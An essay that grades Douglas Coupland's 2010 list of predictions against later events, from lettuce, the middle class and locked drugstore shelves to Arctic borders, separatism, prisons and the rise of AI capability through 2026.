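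Item 13 predicted that pickles and preserves would replace fresh vegetables such as lettuce. This failed, and even very expensive diesel would do little to keep lettuce out of shops. A truck from the Salinas Valley to Toronto burns about 450 gallons and can carry about 20,000 heads. At the September 2026 price, the fuel costs around 14 cents a head, perhaps 7 cents more than in a year when diesel is cheap. Shoppers would notice a higher price long before they gave up lettuce.

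### Work and shops

Coupland predicted that "the middle class is over" (item 6). The Pew Research Center counts people as middle-income if their household income, adjusted for household size, is between two-thirds and double the national median. By that measure, 61 percent of Americans lived in middle-income households in 1971, about 51 percent in 2011 and 51 percent in 2023, so most of the decline came before Coupland wrote. Between 1971 and 2023 the upper-income share rose from 11 to 19 percent and the lower-income share from 27 to 30 percent, which means the people who left the middle did not all fall into a "monoclass."

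Coupland also expected people to go on calling themselves middle-class after the class had vanished, but something closer to the opposite happened. In Gallup's surveys, 63 percent of Americans described themselves as middle or upper-middle class in 2008, 51 percent in 2015 and 54 percent in 2024. The middle-income share barely moved over those years, but many people stopped feeling that they belonged to the middle class, probably because of the recession and the cost of houses and college. Pew's definition doesn't reflect this change because it compares incomes only with one another, not with what they can buy. Item 6 still failed, because the middle class includes half the country.

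His comparison with travel agents is also weaker than it looks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 of them in 2000 and roughly 70,000 in 2010, as travelers began booking their own flights online. But the number then stayed fairly steady until the pandemic. The remaining agents sold cruises, business travel and complicated trips, because customers would still pay for help with these. Total American employment grew by more than 20 million between 2010 and early 2020, so other jobs did not disappear into the "wormhole" with them. These figures don't show whether AI will now eliminate those jobs.

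Item 7 describes a Mexican drugstore where every product is displayed in a glass case and a clerk runs to the back to fetch one. Shivar answered "No?", reasoning that competition from online stores had made shopping in person more hands-on. That was a reasonable verdict for 2020, when American stores locked up razors, baby formula and a few other often-stolen products. Within a few years, drugstores in many cities had also put toothpaste, shampoo and laundry detergent behind plastic doors. In a 2024 survey by the market research company Numerator, about 60 percent of shoppers said they regularly came across locked merchandise. More than a quarter said they would respond by going to another store or giving up on the purchase.

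Retailers gave theft as the reason, but it is less clear how much theft had increased. In late 2023 the National Retail Federation, the industry's main lobbying group, withdrew a claim that organized crime accounted for nearly half of the $94.5 billion in stock that American stores had lost in a year. In January 2023 the chief financial officer of Walgreens had told investors that "maybe we cried too much last year," after the company's stock losses fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 percent of sales. Locking up goods also reduces sales, as Walgreens' chief executive admitted in 2025.

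Coupland gave a completely different reason. The system in item 7 is deliberately inefficient, because it gives "otherwise unemployed people something to do during the day." American drugstores adopted the glass cases without the extra clerks, so a customer presses a button and waits for one of the few employees on duty. Critics say thin staffing and self-checkout made theft easy in the first place. In 2025 CVS tested an app in a few New York stores that let loyalty-program members open the cases themselves. Item 7 hadn't come true by the deadline but did later, at least for the more commonly stolen goods. Even so, it isn't good evidence that Coupland understood where retail was going.

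Coupland predicted in item 18 that "untombed landfills" would glut the market with old goods, but this did not happen. The best-known recovery, from a New Mexico dump in 2014, yielded only about 1,300 Atari game cartridges.

### Weather

In item 4, Coupland predicted that Vancouver, San Diego, Shannon and Liverpool would get "just as much freaky extreme weather" as other places but would avoid the worst heat and cold. The physical reasoning is sound, because the ocean warms and cools slowly and winds off it keep a west coast mild. But in December 2010, two months after the list came out, Britain had its coldest December in at least a century and Ireland froze too, which counted against the prediction about cold.

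The half of the prediction about heat appeared correct until six months after the deadline. In late June 2021, a mass of high-pressure air settled over western North America and trapped hot air beneath it. Lytton, a village inland from Vancouver, reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record, and burned down the next day. The British Columbia Coroners Service attributed 619 deaths to the heat in one week, most of them in and around Greater Vancouver. Nearly all of the victims died indoors, two-thirds were 70 or older, and more than half lived alone.

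Vancouver's airport, beside the sea, stayed far cooler than Lytton, though some of the city's eastern suburbs passed 40°C. The coast moderated the temperature, as Coupland expected, but many people still died. Most of them had no air conditioner, which people in a mild climate have little reason to buy. In July 2022, the temperature reached 37.1°C at Hawarden in Wales, about 20 miles from Liverpool. Item 4 partly held up at the deadline but looks worse now. It still works as a ranking of places by average temperature, but someone who had moved to Vancouver to escape dangerous heat would still have faced it.

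The sea rose only about four centimeters worldwide over the decade, so the Futurismic reader's objection about sea level did not count against Coupland by 2020. The objection is a good one over a longer period, because much of the land south of Vancouver lies behind dikes. In November 2021, extreme rain washed out every highway between Vancouver and the rest of Canada. Some grocery shelves emptied, and the province rationed gasoline. For about a week, Vancouver, one of Coupland's four refuges, came closer to his world without trucks than it had during any oil shortage.

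### Borders and prisons

Item 19 compares the Arctic with Antarctica, which Coupland describes as "pie-sliced into unenforceable wedges." The comparison was doubtful from the start. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and a 1959 treaty sets those claims aside. The Arctic is an ocean surrounded by countries, and the ordinary law of the sea gives each of them rights off its own coast. Three weeks before the list appeared, Norway and Russia signed a treaty dividing the Barents Sea and ending a 40-year dispute.

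The eight Arctic countries also divided responsibility for search and rescue in 2011 and agreed to cooperate on oil spills in 2013. In 2022 Canada and Denmark drew a border across Hans Island, a bare rock they had disputed for decades. The nearest thing to Coupland's "everyone/no one space" is the international water around the North Pole, where nine countries and the European Union agreed in 2018 to ban commercial fishing for at least 16 years. Even there, Russia, Denmark and Canada have filed overlapping claims to the seabed.

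The disputes also count against item 19. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members of the Arctic Council, the main forum for Arctic countries, suspended most of their work with it. Donald Trump proposed buying Greenland from Denmark in 2019 and pressed much harder after returning to office. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on European countries that stood in the way, then dropped the threat after talks with the head of NATO. In a January 2025 poll, 85 percent of Greenlanders opposed joining the United States. Item 19 failed because governments care so much about who owns what. That is also why it's "getting awkward up there," which is Shivar's reason for calling the prediction "totally true."

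Item 20 describes North America breaking up as the Eastern Bloc did in 1989, starting with Quebec. Quebecers had come within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995. In the decade after the list, the separatist Parti Québécois governed for only 19 months, without a majority, and held no referendum. It won three seats in the 2022 election but returned to power on October 5, 2026, raising the prospect of a third referendum, according to The Canadian Press' *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026).

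The result supports the prediction less than it seems to. The Parti Québécois won 59 of 127 seats on 28 percent of the vote, according to 98.5's *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois* (2026). Fournier notes in *Politique-fiction* (2026) that support for sovereignty has dropped below 30 percent in most polls, and that the party promised to hold no referendum until Trump leaves office in January 2029. A poll in Global News' *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority* (2026) suggests that the party could have won a majority if it had not pledged to hold a referendum in its first term.

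Alberta, which Coupland did not mention, voted first, on October 19, 2026, on a non-binding question about whether to begin the legal process toward a binding referendum on leaving Canada. About 75 percent chose to stay, according to preliminary results in CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026). Cournoyer (2026), in *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, found that support for staying was strong across the province and strongest in Calgary, Edmonton and First Nations communities.

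Coupland wrote only that California "contemplates" splitting in two, which was an easy prediction to fulfil, and some Californians did propose dividing the state. The investor Tim Draper paid for a campaign to split it into six, which failed to collect enough valid signatures in 2014. His next plan, for three states, qualified for the 2018 ballot before the state's supreme court removed it. In 2025 a Republican leader in the legislature proposed a separate state for the inland counties, in protest at new electoral maps. California is still one state, and these plans had more to do with political representation than with the "fiscal and non-fiscal" halves Coupland imagined.

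Coupland predicted that Cuba would become "a Club Med with weapons." It moved partway toward the Club Med part after Barack Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015, and it received about 4.7 million visitors in 2018. But Trump tightened the travel rules again and the pandemic closed the hotels. By 2024 the number of visitors had fallen to about 2.2 million, and the island was having repeated nationwide blackouts. Item 20 as a whole failed, and the votes of 2026 have not brought it much closer to coming true.

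Item 42 predicted that people would shop online from jail cells because of "over-criminalization of the populace." The American prison population had just stopped growing when Coupland wrote. State and federal prisons held about 1.61 million people at the end of 2010 and 1.43 million at the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The number fell to about 1.22 million in 2020, when the pandemic slowed the courts and led some prisons to release people early, and had risen only to 1.25 million by 2023. The United States still imprisons an unusually large share of its people, but jail did not become one of "the two poles of society," as Coupland had predicted it would.

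Item 42 partly held up, because prisoners now shop on screens in their cells, but there are fewer prisoners than when Coupland made the joke. Companies that already ran prison phone services began giving inmates tablets, often free, and charging for the content. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, found that 12 states had such contracts by 2019. Inmates can buy songs, films, games and electronic messages to their families, but only from the company's own store. In West Virginia that year, one supplier charged inmates by the minute to read books that were free on Project Gutenberg, an online library.

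## The prediction that something smarter than us would emerge

The heading of item 14 is "Something smarter than us is going to emerge," and the only text under it is "Thank you, algorithms and cloud computing." The "thank you" could be sincere or sarcastic. Coupland did not define "smarter," name a year within the decade, or say what the new thing would do to people or whether anyone could control it. The item comes between the end of lettuce and advice on finding someone to change your diaper in old age, and it is calmer than either. It contains no argument that AI is dangerous, so it is not an early warning about AI.

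The prediction also doesn't mention the people who would build something smarter than us. "Emerge" suggests something that happens by itself, and Coupland took the same view of technology in general in item 3 of *A radical pessimist's guide to the next 10 years*, where he wrote that new technologies arrive "no matter who invents them or where or how."

The blogger at Futurismic disliked the list's gloom but was fairly relaxed about item 14. The blogger wrote that transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their biological limits, would see it as "a net positive" if people steered things in the right direction, and usually agreed with them, at least "on days less fraught than this one." The need for steering raises the question of control, which Coupland had skipped.

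### What specialists expected in 2010

In 2010 no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long, and computers could beat the best people only at narrow tasks. IBM's Deep Blue had defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Watson would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* four months after the list appeared. The day after the list came out, *The New York Times* revealed that Google was testing self-driving cars on California roads, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble.

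A small group of researchers wanted to build machines with general abilities, which they called artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at the group's March 2009 conference. Respondents estimated when AI would pass a Turing test (converse well enough to be taken for a human), solve problems as well as a third grader, do Nobel-quality science and surpass humans. The median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020 and a 50 percent chance by 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, so the typical respondent therefore gave it at most about a 10 percent chance by Coupland's deadline.

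Four of the 21 also put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60 percent, whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AI to pass a Turing test.

People who attend an AGI conference are likely to be optimistic about AGI. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41 percent thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent answered "never." Goertzel and colleagues present this poll as broadly in line with their own survey, an interpretation that favors their side. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) questioned participants at an Oxford conference and got a median estimate of a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. They acknowledged that the group was too small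 and self-selected to prove anything in particular.

A well-informed person in 2010 would have recognized Coupland's idea but found his timing bold. Even Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known enthusiast, didn't expect machines to match human intelligence until 2029.

### How smart AI was in 2020 and 2026

"Smarter than us" could mean better than the best people in some fields, better than people at most intellectual work, or better at all of it.

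By 2020 software was better than the best people in several fields. The most famous was Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. But Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess 13 years before Coupland wrote the list. If being the best at one difficult game is enough, item 14 was already true in 2010 and shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

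No software in 2020 was better than people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released that year, could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. After seeing a few examples, it added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics, it scored 44 percent. Guessing would have earned 25 percent, and the test's designers estimated that experts would get about 90 percent.

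Few people would call a chess program smarter than they are, because it can only play chess. Coupland's heading naturally implies broader ability, so item 14 had not come true by the deadline. Shivar, who had already tried ChatGPT, still answered "Not quite yet," but called the advances "amazing to watch."

Much has changed by December 2026, most of all in mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been unproven since 1859. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof consists of 175,187 files of code, about 17 million lines, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities'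 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on November 21, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

People have barely begun to understand the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, and the November 22 draft still assumes 13 intermediate claims. A 940-page draft by a human author, also offered as a proof of the hypothesis, appeared online the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the 940-page draft.

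Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so the proof is not the work of a machine alone. But Torres also mentions 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

AI is weaker at ordinary paid work, though it is improving quickly. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as human professionals, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The best system initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though professionals still did better work on most of the projects.

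In forecasting, the best AI systems and professionals are about even. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly has a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, professionals still took the top four places. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

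AI is therefore not yet better than people at all intellectual work. Whether it is better at most of it depends on the comparison. The freelance results suggest that specialists working in their own fields still win more often than they lose. But people judge one another less strictly, and someone can be smarter than their dentist without being good at dentistry. By that ordinary standard, item 14 came true late, because no single person could match professionals on two-fifths of those freelance projects, tie with a team of expert forecasters and help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

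### Algorithms, cloud computing and data

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computer to follow, and cloud computing means renting machines in someone else's data center. Both terms were familiar by October 2010. Amazon had rented out computers by the hour since 2006, and a week before the list appeared, American regulators had reported on the role of an automated selling program in that May's stock market "flash crash."

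These two causes explain much of computers' success at Go. The original AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules and played millions of games against itself, adjusting its play according to who won. A good learning procedure and a great deal of computing were enough for it to win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

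Training a language model starts with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that at first produces nonsense. The network receives a passage of text and predicts the next word. The training program compares this prediction with the real word and changes the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After a huge number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next word.

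The algorithms included the method of adjustment, which dates from well before 2010, and the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, so engineers can divide the work among thousands of chips. Cloud computing supplied those chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in Microsoft's cloud, and the computing company Lambda estimated that the job would have taken one chip 355 years.

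Coupland's line leaves out the text that language models learn from. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments, most of them from the web. Data mattered just as much in image recognition. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the network behind the 2012 breakthrough on two gaming graphics cards, without the cloud, but he also needed 1.2 million labeled photographs.

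The importance of data was already known in 2010. A year earlier, three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, had argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple methods with a lot of data usually beat elaborate methods with less. Coupland described some such data in item 16, where people's "blog residues" become part of their digital double, but he did not connect it with item 14.

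Companies have since added a kind of training closer to AlphaGo Zero's. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This is one reason AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in, say, video animation.

Coupland's explanation was incomplete, but by mentioning cloud computing it improved on that of many specialists. Most of those at the 2009 conference doubted that even $100 billion a year would bring AGI much closer, and several thought so much money would slow research down. One told Goertzel and colleagues that "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment." None of the specific technical approaches on the questionnaire, which included neural networks, had strong support from more than a few respondents. Much of the later progress came from training neural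 networks with far more computing power, which is very expensive.

### Coupland's own work with AI

Near the end of the decade, Google invited Coupland to try a language model as a writing tool. The result was "Slogans for the Class of 2030," a set of 25 text artworks for people then in their early teens who would graduate from university in 2030. Henry (2021), in *Douglas Coupland fuses AI and art to inspire students*, describes how Google's researchers trained the model further on 30 years of Coupland's writing, more than a million words. They then added social media posts on selected topics so that the model would produce short, topical statements.

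Coupland found the slogans by reading through long "data dumps" of output in which characters from different novels talked to one another. They include "I Like To Think Of My Soul As A Machine," "You Have To Clone The Human Race" and the less impressive "A Person Has To Be Unique To Be Unique." The slogans appeared on screens in Vancouver, Calgary and Toronto after Google released the project on June 29, 2021.

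In an artist's statement in Google Arts & Culture's *Slogans for the Class of 2030 by Douglas Coupland*, Coupland compared the process to the cut-up method of the novelist William Burroughs, who rearranged pieces of text in the 1950s and 1960s. Cut-ups produce jarring clashes, but the model made Coupland feel he was meeting "a parallel universe Doug." He answered the question of whether he had written the slogans with "Yes. No." and added that they could not have existed without him.

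The statement is very different from the idea behind item 14. Coupland thought AI attracted too much paranoia and described it as a way of finding signals in noise. He wrote that it was "not an alien intelligence" but "new ways of looking at ourselves." That was a fair description of a model that recombined his own sentences, though he was writing for a project that Google ran and publicized.

The day before the release, *Dazed* published an interview about a different project, a book Coupland had made with Shumon Basar and Hans Ulrich Obrist. In the interview, *This novel asks how humans can weather this era of extreme change* (Bertolino and Cafolla, 2021), Coupland rejects "prediction" as "a charged word" and prefers to talk about identifying tendencies in the culture. That autumn, *Maclean's* quoted him as being "high on humanity" and described him, in its own words, as still hopeful "in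 the face of burgeoning AI."

The artist's statement contains one guess about the future of AI. Coupland wondered whether one could create "a new Doug App," answered "Possibly," and asked why anyone would want it when they could become an app of their own. ChatGPT came out less than a year and a half later, and anyone could ask it for a page in the style of Douglas Coupland.
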